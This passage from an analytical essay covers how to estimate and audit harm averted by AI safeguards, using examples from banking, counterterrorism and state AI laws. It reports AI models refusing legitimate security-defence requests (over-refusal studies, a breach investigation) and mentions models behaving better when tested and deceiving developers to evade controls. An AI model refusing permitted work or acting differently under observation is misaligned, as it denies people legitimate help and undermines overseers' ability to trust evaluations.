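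A California court has coordinated a number of cases about ChatGPT and mental health, and their records may show in detail what the chatbot wrote. But a court hears from people who came to harm, not from those who had similar conversations and recovered, so the cases can't provide a rate of harm.

Researchers would need health records to estimate how much harm to users a safeguard averts. With users' consent, an independent body could match people whose conversations showed signs of crisis to records of later emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths. It would have to include people who stopped using the chatbot, since they may have moved to another one or become too ill to write. Launching an update in stages, in a random order, would provide a comparison group of people who had not yet received it.

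Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people showing signs of crisis goes to hospital after self-harm within a month. By the same formula as for agents' accidents, detecting a halving of that rate would take about 46,000 people in each group, and detecting a 5% reduction would take about 6 million. Follow-up questionnaires about suicidal thoughts would need fewer participants, because such thoughts are much more common. But the people who agree to answer may be less ill than those who don't, and a fall in suicidal thoughts would still not show how many injuries or deaths the update had prevented.

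## Combining the evidence into a range

Most companies will have a count of bans, a sample of cases that reviewers have read, perhaps one experiment, and several guesses, and few will ever match millions of users to hospital records. To estimate averted harm, analysts multiply the figures they have and work out how uncertain the answer is.

### Ten thousand banned accounts

Suppose that a company bans 10,000 accounts for fraud in a year. It wants to know how much money this saved the public, compared with leaving the accounts open and keeping every other safeguard:

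averted loss = accounts banned × share malicious × share stopped × extra victims each × loss per victim

The company knows only the first number. For each of the others, it has a range that it thinks is 90% likely to contain the true value. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Illustrative quantity | Low | High | Middle value | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that were truly malicious | 30% | 90% | 52% | 4% |
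| Malicious users stopped and not displaced | 5% | 50% | 16% | 20% |
| Extra victims each would have reached through AI | 0.1 | 5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Loss per victim | $200 | $2,000 | $632 | 20% |

"Extra victims" are those whom a fraudster could reach only with the AI system, so 0.1 means one extra victim for every ten fraudsters.

Multiplying all the lows gives $3,000, and multiplying all the highs gives $45 million. This range is wider than it needs to be. Each quantity has a 5% chance of being below its low, so if the errors are unrelated, the chance that all four are below their lows is 1 in 160,000. Usually some guesses are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

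To allow for this, the company can treat each quantity as lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits estimates that are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median of each quantity is then the square root of the product of its low and high values. Multiplying the four medians and the 10,000 accounts together gives about $370,000.

For the width of the final range, the company takes the logarithm of high ÷ low for each quantity, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root:

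√[(ln 3)² + (ln 10)² + (ln 50)² + (ln 10)²] ≈ 5.21

The top of the 90% interval is therefore exp(5.21), or about 183, times the bottom. Centred on $370,000, the interval runs from about $27,000 to $5 million.

The lognormal curve fits percentages imperfectly, and here it implies a 2% or 3% chance that more than 100% of the banned accounts were malicious. An analyst can avoid this by choosing a curve that stops at 100% and using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* to combine estimates for nine kinds of AI-assisted hacking.

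The average of the possible savings, weighted by likelihood, is about $1.3 million. It is higher than the median because a few very large values pull it up. Suppose the bans cost the company $500,000 a year to carry out. There is only a 42% chance that they saved the public more than that, so they probably weren't worth the money, even though the average saving is more than twice the cost. Someone deciding whether to fund many such programmes should look at the average, since the few big successes would pay for the rest, but should also know how much it depends on unlikely values.

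### Measure the widest range first

The table's last column shows how much each quantity contributes to the width of the final range, measured as its share of the variance on the log scale. The number of extra victims contributes 56%, because its high value is 50 times its low value.

The share of accounts that were malicious contributes only 4% of the uncertainty. It is also the easiest input to measure, since the company can have reviewers read a random sample of its own bans. But even if the company learned the exact share and it matched the middle value, the interval would shrink only to between $29,000 and $4.7 million.

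The company would have to look outside its own records to learn about extra victims. It could trace the websites and payment accounts of a few hundred banned fraudsters, ask banks how many people had complained about each, and compare those counts with the counts for similar fraudsters who did not use AI. If this narrowed the range from 50-fold to fivefold around the same middle value, the interval would be $55,000 to $2.5 million. A few large gangs might account for most of the victims, so the sample would have to be big enough to include some of those gangs.

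Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked nine security experts about ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. But across all nine kinds of attack, the four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single measurement would have helped as much as in the fraud example.

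### Guesses that are wrong together

Errors cancel only if they are unrelated. If the same optimistic fraud team supplies all four ranges, it may set them all too high. The next table shows how the 90% interval changes while the median stays at $370,000.

| Illustrative assumption about the four ranges | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent | $27,000 to $5 million |
| Every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 | $7,700 to $17.5 million |
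| Errors are perfectly correlated | $3,000 to $45 million |
| Errors are independent, but each range has only a 50% chance of containing the truth | $640 to $210 million |

Perfect correlation brings back the range from multiplying all the lows and all the highs. Overconfidence, in the last row, does even more damage.

Some correlations narrow the range instead. If the banned fraudsters are more professional than the company thinks, they probably reach more victims and take more from each, but they are more likely to have another tool ready. The company's guesses about victims and losses would make its estimate too low, while its guess about replacement tools would make it too high. Before choosing a correlation, an analyst should therefore ask what might make several guesses wrong at once, and in which direction.

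Extra uncertainty also raises the average. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the average saving is $5.8 million instead of $1.3 million, even though the company has no new evidence that its bans are more effective. If a company published only the average, its bans would seem to save more when its estimate was less certain.

The same effect helped produce an odd result in Murray and colleagues' work, where the estimated harm from two kinds of attack fell when attackers used current AI. For most scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and the simulated estimates sometimes had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the estimates for attacks without AI. Those ranges left out unlikely but very costly outcomes, which lowered the average. The simulated estimates also allowed for AI tools hindering some attackers, so the narrower ranges explain only part of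 the fall. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

The fraud formula leaves out deterrence because it starts with banned accounts, and no choice of correlation corrects for that. If the bans deterred as many fraudsters as they caught, and the two groups were otherwise alike, the true saving would be about twice the formula's estimate. The company should estimate deterrence separately and add it, since multiplying by another factor would suggest that deterrence must rise and fall with the number of bans.

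### A model with $28.6 billion of averted harm

Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their calculations too. They assumed that determined attackers could get past them, and suggested that later models could include a multiplier for an attacker's chance of getting unrestricted access. Anterola and colleagues used multipliers of this sort in July 2026, in a model of how much AI adds to cybercrime:

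added harm = sum over types of attack of (harm with AI − harm without AI)

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion baseline for cybercrime among ten types of attack, from phishing to the disruption of whole countries. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts, that 12% of these succeed, and that each success costs $10,000:

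80 million × 20% × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

The harm from all ten types totals $67.9 billion a year for a system as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone could use it through a public API (a connection that lets outside software use the system). The researchers then multiply the harm by a number that depends on how the company releases the system.

| How the company releases the system | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
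|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Company's own staff only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Subtracting the third row from the second gives $28.6 billion a year in harm averted by safety filters. This figure comes directly from the chosen multipliers, which average about 0.58 for filters. It would have been $6.8 billion with a multiplier of 0.9 and $54.3 billion with 0.2. Anterola and colleagues call the multipliers "uncited author priors and audit targets, not measured safeguard properties".

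The multipliers for filters are also hard to defend in detail. Under them, filters remove 40% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 55% from the most skilled, although skilled attackers should find filters easier to get around. The multipliers for vetted customers follow a more natural order, since vetting excludes nearly all amateurs but fewer government hackers, who can pose as legitimate businesses.

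Other inputs could move the total in either direction. The researchers assume that 60% of AI-assisted ransomware attacks on large companies succeed, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. When they multiply the chances of completing each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%. They point out the discrepancy but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% for both types of attack that depend on the 60% would lower the total to about $52 billion. Counting the benefit of defenders' use of AI, which the researchers leave out, would lower it further.

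On the other hand, the calculation applies AI's higher success rates only to the extra attacks. If AI made the existing attacks succeed at those rates too, the total would rise by $96.5 billion to about $164 billion.

Anterola and colleagues publish point estimates and leave intervals to later work. Even if every multiplier were exactly right, uncertainty in the $500 billion baseline would put the effect of filters anywhere from $5.7 billion to $57 billion.

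The model is more useful for setting a target. The researchers calculate that safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level with a public API to bring the estimated added harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion. An auditor could then test whether a company's identity checks and filters come close to that level. Setting the target requires an estimate of the added harm, but not a guess about how well the safeguards work.

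### How large would the risk have to be?

Mueller and Stewart apply similar reasoning to government spending on terrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, start with the cost of a security measure and calculate how much risk there would have to be for the measure to pay for itself. This is a break-even test:

break-even risk = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk removed)

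As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and removes 90% of the risk of an attack that would do $1 billion of damage.

$20 million ÷ ($1 billion × 90%) ≈ 2.2%

The safeguard pays for itself if the chance of such an attack without it is more than about 2.2% a year, or one attack every 45 years.

Mueller and Stewart estimate that American spending on domestic counterterrorism rose by about $75 billion a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They put the cost of an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing at about $500 million, so the extra spending would have to prevent 150 such attacks a year to break even. If it halved the risk, there would have to be 300 such attacks a year without any security measures. In the 12 years after 2001, the authorities uncovered 54 Islamist terrorist plots and attacks in the United States, and many of the plots were small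 or unrealistic. Mueller and Stewart conclude that the increase was not worth its cost.

The FBI's counterterrorism work did better. It cost about $3 billion a year. If it removed 90% of the risk, it would pay for itself by preventing one $200 billion attack on the scale of September 11 every 60 years. Mueller and Stewart accept that some people will find that rate plausible, while others will see September 11 as an aberration. They say their method helps people think about the decision but leaves the decision to them.

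The break-even figure also depends on which losses are included. In a similar calculation for 2002 to 2017, the Cato Institute, an American think tank, valued each life at $15 million and found that all counterterrorism spending would have had to save 188,740 lives to break even, or nearly 12,000 a year. Terrorists killed 172 people in that period. But the calculation includes only lives, which made up a tenth of the losses from September 11 in Mueller and Stewart's estimate, so it overstates how many lives the spending had to save.

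A break-even test is useful because it doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk. People who think the annual risk is 5% and people who think it is 20% can agree that it is above 2.2% and that the safeguard is worth buying. The test can also cover deterrence, as long as the share of the risk that the safeguard removes includes attacks it discourages people from attempting.

Break-even analysis doesn't help when experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even risk. In the earlier invented example, five experts' estimates of the annual chance of a mass-casualty attack ran from 0.01% to 5%. If such an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the break-even risk falls to 0.22%. The median estimate, 0.2%, is just below that and the mean, 1.3%, is well above it, so the decision depends on how much weight to give the two most worried experts.

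Estimating the share of the risk that the safeguard removes also requires estimating what would happen without it, so the test only partly avoids the original problem. If the safeguard removes 30% of the risk instead of 90%, the break-even risk for a $1 billion loss triples to 6.7%.

A company can also pass the test too easily by applying it to each safeguard separately. Suppose it already has one safeguard that removes 90% of the risk and buys a second, also for $20 million, that removes 90% of what is left. The second removes only 9% of the original risk, so it pays for itself only if the risk without either safeguard is above 22% a year. Mueller and Stewart similarly assume that older security measures and public vigilance had removed 45% of the risk of terrorism before the new spending began.

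Passing the test shows that buying the safeguard was reasonable if the assumptions were right, but not that the safeguard averted any harm. Buying fire insurance can likewise be reasonable even if the house never burns down.

### What honest users pay

A break-even test should count a safeguard's costs to everyone, including those outside the company's budget. In banking, Pol's estimate of more than $300 billion a year covers compliance spending by banks and other businesses. It doesn't include the losses of customers whose accounts banks close as too risky, a practice known as de-risking.

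Suppose a bank earns $2,000 a year from a charity that works in a war zone and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the account will lead to a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $5,000, so the bank gains by closing the account, even if almost every charity of this kind is honest. Banks do face this incentive, though the figures here are invented. The charity may then be unable to pay its staff, and this harm appears in neither the bank's accounts nor the statistics on seized money.

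AI models also refuse some requests from security defenders, because defenders ask about the same malware and break-ins as attackers do. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, if vague answers count as refusals. The rate was 34.3% for requests for help analysing malware and 43.8% for those about making a system harder to attack.

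Students who said they were authorised to do the work were refused more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). The sensitivity of their tasks doesn't fully explain the gap, because refusals fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed the statements from the same requests. Today's models may behave differently, and a refusal rate doesn't measure how many systems stayed vulnerable as a result.

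In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models blocked the company's requests to analyse the attack because the requests contained the intruder's commands and code. Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

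In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. Bianco, who works for the security firm Cisco Talos, sensibly recommends that security teams track how often models refuse them and keep a less restricted model ready. But Bianco's claim that attackers face none of this penalty goes too far. The hackers in Anthropic's threat reports were using Claude, so its safeguards must hinder some attackers.

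The Hugging Face case also shows how to measure the harm a refusal does to a defender. It is the difference between what the defender could have done with the blocked model and what it did with the next-best tool, just as uplift is the difference for an attacker. Hugging Face lost some time but still completed the analysis. A hospital with no substitute ready might lose time and be unable to complete the analysis at all.

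AI companies can directly measure some of the performance lost to safeguards by comparing the same model with stricter and looser ones. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos with fewer. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because safeguards against hacking interfered with unrelated tasks. Nobody has a comparably direct measurement of how much crime those safeguards prevent.

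Companies can also reduce the burden on honest users without removing the safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers it, so an honest user loses only the difference in quality between the two answers. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking fields such as virology. If nearly all the blocks it removed were mistakes, the company gave up little protection.

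Companies deliberately accept some mistakes in exchange for a wider margin of safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models explains that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless requests because the models have become better at hacking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations that work on security or biomedical research to apply for the less restricted version. This helps defenders who apply in advance, but a company that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to apply.

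Small losses add up when a safeguard affects many people. In the earlier illustration, a classifier blocked 950 malicious conversations and 1 million harmless ones. If each harmless conversation blocked wastes five minutes of the user's time, worth $2.50, honest users lose $2.5 million in total. The classifier breaks even only if the malicious conversations it blocks would have done at least about $2,600 of damage each, on average. A conversation that helps with ransomware could easily do that much damage, but one that produces fake product reviews probably wouldn't.

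These costs can also change the result of the fraud estimate. If half of the 10,000 banned accounts belonged to honest people and each lost $50 worth of time and work, the bans cost them $250,000. The company spent another $500,000, for a total of $750,000. The average saving of $1.3 million is still larger, but the chance that the bans saved more than they cost falls from 42% to 33%.

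## Reporting and auditing the estimate

The company in the fraud example could truthfully publish any of three figures for what its bans saved the public: $370,000 (the median), $1.3 million (the average) or "up to $5 million". All three come from the same calculation, so it matters who chooses which one to publish and what they stand to gain.

### Who gains from which figure

An AI company usually gains from a high figure for averted harm. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply to a critic in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed costly things the company had done for safety. To explain the strength of its biological safeguards, he said the company had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". The wording is careful, because a potential attempt may not have been a real one, but Amodei was using the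 blocks to argue that people should trust the company. A company that wants to loosen an unpopular classifier has the opposite incentive, since a low figure suggests that the change would sacrifice little protection.

Regulators can also gain from a high figure, which makes an existing rule look successful, or from a low figure for voluntary safeguards, which helps justify a new rule. Firms that sell monitoring software do better if customers believe that there is a lot of crime and that software stops much of it. Critics of a company, or of surveillance in general, prefer a low figure. These motives don't make a figure wrong, but they are a good reason to have someone with no stake in the result check it.

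### How FATF grades countries

Banking has a long-established system of outside checks. For its first two decades, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) mainly looked at whether countries had adopted the rules it recommended. *An Inquiry into a Disciplinary Transnational Legal Order* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2019) describes how this worked between 2004 and 2012. Assessors sent a long questionnaire, visited for two or three weeks and rated the country on a checklist. By that standard the system succeeded, since almost every country had joined FATF or one of its regional counterparts and passed the necessary laws. But the researchers found that FATF had paid very little attention to whether the laws worked.

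FATF changed its method in 2013 and began using the new one in 2014. Assessors still check a country's laws, but they also rate the effectiveness of its money-laundering controls on 11 "immediate outcomes", according to the Tax Justice Network (2018), a campaign group. These include whether the police make good use of financial intelligence, prosecutors convict launderers and courts confiscate criminals' money. Assessors grade each outcome as high, substantial, moderate or low.

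None of the 11 outcomes is a fall in crime. A country can earn a good grade by convicting many launderers, but it may have many to convict because its banks are easy to abuse. Levi, Reuter and Halliday also found that evaluations under the new method still made little use of data. Part of the problem is that an assessor who learns of 200 convictions has no base rate to compare them with, so can't tell whether the police caught half the country's launderers or one in a thousand.

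FATF relies on expert judgement to rate effectiveness because, according to its methodology, people can draw contradictory conclusions from the same raw numbers. FATF tells assessors that the rating is not a statistical exercise and that they should interpret data in light of each country's circumstances. The Dutch experience supports this approach, since a formula based on the number of reports would have marked the country down when its banks filed fewer but better reports.

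Outsiders can't easily check expert judgement. *Anti-money laundering ratings* re-analysed the grades of every country evaluated by then and concluded that they offer "surprisingly little policy-relevant information". Governments also have strong reasons to argue with the assessors, because a poor rating can make it harder and more expensive for a country to use international banks. Halliday and colleagues report that officials see the draft and usually comment on it several times before publication. Germany, which was in no real danger of being blacklisted, sent a delegation to Washington to discuss a critical draft by the IMF.

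FATF's current round of assessments began in 2024. FATF now aims to assess each country every six years instead of about every ten, focus on its biggest risks, and give its government three years to complete a list of specific improvements. It also grades banks separately from businesses such as casinos, law firms and estate agents, so good banks can no longer make up for poorly supervised lawyers. These changes should make the grades more current and more useful to governments. But FATF still uses 11 outcomes and four grades, and doesn't require anyone to estimate how much crime the controls prevented.

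Moiseienko's *The Forgotten History of Anti-Money Laundering Law* gives a more basic reason why success is hard to measure. The system has two conflicting aims, to keep criminals out of banks and to watch what they do there. One British compliance expert even wanted criminals as customers so that the bank could report them. Moiseienko points out that failure at either aim can be obvious, as when banks file no reports at all, but it is hard to imagine data that would prove success.

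When an AI company bans a scammer, it cuts off the scammer's access but can no longer see what the scammer is doing, which might have helped the police. A company should therefore say whether it was trying to cut off access or help the police before it presents a number of bans or police referrals as a success.

### What was left of 54 terrorist plots

An auditor can also take a claim apart one case at a time. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans. Officials responded that surveillance had helped to stop 54 terrorist plots around the world. (These are not the 54 plots and attacks that Mueller and Stewart counted inside the United States.)

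The 54 cases covered more than one programme. The telephone programme recorded who called whom and when, but not what they said. A separate programme read the messages of foreigners abroad. Defenders of the telephone programme could cite all 54 cases, including those in which telephone records had played no part.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published its review of the telephone programme on January 23, 2014, according to its chairman's statement to Congress (Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*). Its members could see classified files. The government had linked the telephone records to 12 of the 54 cases. For each case, the Board examined what the records had contributed to the investigation and whether investigators could have learned the same thing another way.

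| Cases | Number |
|---|---|
| In the officials' claim | 54 |
| Linked to the telephone records | 12 |
| In which the records arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| In which they uncovered an unknown plot or stopped an attack | 0 |

The one suspect was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali terrorist group. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might have found him without the programme. In the other cases, the records mostly either gave investigators more contacts of people they already knew about or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. The FBI could usually get those contacts by other means. EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) quotes the conclusion that the programme "has not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". The blog post *PCLOB on NSA metadata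 collection* (2014) reproduces the Board's overview.

This kind of audit can also support the programme. In July 2014 the same Board reviewed the surveillance of foreigners and found about 30 cases in which the surveillance had revealed previously unknown terrorists or plots.

Rachel Brand, one of two Board members who dissented from parts of the January report, objected that a preventive programme shouldn't have to prove it had already been the key to stopping an unknown attack. Brand was right that a case-by-case audit leaves out deterrence and any future attack the programme might help stop. But officials had chosen to defend the programme with a number of cases, so it was fair to check them.

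An AI company's list of disrupted operations could go through the same process. Suppose a company says it disrupted 1,000 scam operations. Auditors read the full files on a random 50 and decide that the ban prevented losses in 5 of them. Scaled up to all 1,000, that is about 100 operations, with a 95% interval from roughly 33 to 218. The auditors have to draw the sample themselves, because the company would offer its best cases. Each auditor should also judge the cases alone before they compare answers, because whether losses would have occurred without the ban is a matter of opinion.

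### Low risk for another reason

Some of this scrutiny takes up Anthropic's staff time and embarrasses the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The company breaks the argument into claims that a reviewer can examine one by one. One claim is that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities. Others concern safeguards, and the company is less confident about some of these. For example, it considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model were thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing.

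METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company left out of the public version.

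A company therefore can't cite METR's agreement as evidence that its safeguards work. A model that isn't capable enough to do much damage is low-risk even if its safeguards do nothing. If a more capable model later relies on the same safeguards, the earlier low rating will not have shown that they don't work.

The doubt about detection matters as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low" rating then favours low risk by only 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, which is as weak as the evidence from ten years without an attack. One reason for such doubt is that models may behave better when they notice they are being tested, as METR (2026) had already noted in its March review of an earlier Anthropic report.

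An auditor also has to check that the safeguard was running. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risk for the worse after discovering the 11-month gap in its classifiers. For part of that time, the company had counted on a safeguard that was switched off for about 50,000 contractors.

### How independent is the auditor?

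METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing.

METR saw far more evidence for its next assessment, on the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This time readers could see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. That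 list is a sensible compromise, because readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

Since October 15, six METR staff have had almost the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's risk team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Amodei has compared such evaluators to supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

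In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, METR shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. METR has criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR depends on Anthropic's permission and has no legal powers like those a bank supervisor has over a bank.

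An auditor can improve a count even without legal powers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the fourth of its hacking incidents only while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

### What the new state laws will reveal

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

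- Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which generally means that a single event involving the model kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
- Outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

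New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, which begin in 2028.

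These laws should produce prompt notice of disasters but very little data for estimating averted harm. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge killed or injured 35 people, which is below California's threshold of more than 50. Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems during tests, but nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, so those incidents probably would not qualify either. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of reported incidents without naming the companies. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

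Suppose the summary shows four incidents one year and two the next. Better safeguards could explain the fall, but so could chance or a drop in use. Incident reports don't include how many people attempted misuse, how many requests the company blocked, what blocked users did next, or how many conversations and tasks the company's models handled. Researchers can estimate how many crashes Waymo averted because they have its mileage as well as its crash count, and an AI law could similarly require companies to report how much people use their systems. Legislators would have to define the counts carefully and avoid penalties that encourage over-reporting, or companies might start filing unnecessary reports to protect themselves, as banks have.

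SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban could discourage a company from inventing a figure for catastrophes averted, but it doesn't cover claims about everyday fraud, and a vague claim would be hard to prove false.

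Illinois's audits could do more, depending on what the auditors examine. If auditors only confirm that a company followed its own published procedures, they will repeat FATF's early practice of checking rules but not results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing audits before the science is ready to support them, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute.

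### A report on one page

A standard form would give auditors such a claim to check. The one below uses the invented fraud example and assumes the company has already sampled its bans to find out how many were mistaken.

| Entry | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Claim | Banning 10,000 accounts for fraud in 2026 reduced victims' losses by about $370,000. |
| Baseline | The same accounts left open, with every other safeguard kept. |
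| Counts and error rates | Reviewers read a random 400 of the 10,000 bans and judged 52% of the accounts malicious, give or take 5 percentage points. The other 4,800 or so bans cost honest users about $240,000, which the claim does not subtract. |
| Substitution | We assume that 5% to 50% of malicious users stopped and did not move to another tool. We have not measured this. |
| Comparison | None yet. Banks have agreed to help us compare 300 banned fraudsters with 300 similar ones who did not use AI. |
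| Range | $29,000 to $4.7 million (90% interval), if the errors in our assumptions are unrelated. The average is about $1.2 million. |
| Largest assumption | AI would have let each fraudster reach between 0.1 and 5 extra victims. |
| Refuting observation | We will withdraw the claim if the comparison, due by June 30, 2027, finds fewer than 0.1 extra victims per fraudster. |
| Who checked it | An outside auditor drew the sample of 400, confirmed that the bans had taken effect and repeated the calculation. We could redact personal details but not conclusions. |

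The estimate looks less impressive on the form than it would in a press release. The middle estimate is $130,000 after subtracting honest users' losses, and the company admits that it has no comparison group and has not measured displacement. A regulator can see from the same page that paying for a comparison group would be more useful than asking for another year of ban counts.

Many claims will reach regulators in a looser form. Several signs suggest that a claim is weak, and most of them point to something the regulator can ask for:

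- The company gives a total without a period or a baseline. If it can't supply them on request, it probably never made an estimate.
- A count rose in the same year that the company changed what it counted. It should be able to produce that year's figure under the old definition.
- The examples are all successes, and the company picked them. The regulator should ask for a random sample, including cases where the harm happened anyway.
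- The company describes its model as too weak to help criminals when it discusses risk, but as dangerous when it discusses what its safeguards prevented.
- It credits safeguards for a low risk that the model's limited abilities would explain just as well. A test with the safeguards switched off would help to separate the two.
- The range is narrow, but the assumption that matters most came from the team whose work the estimate is supposed to judge.
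- The auditor saw only documents that the company selected, or can't say whether redactions removed evidence that its conclusions depended on.
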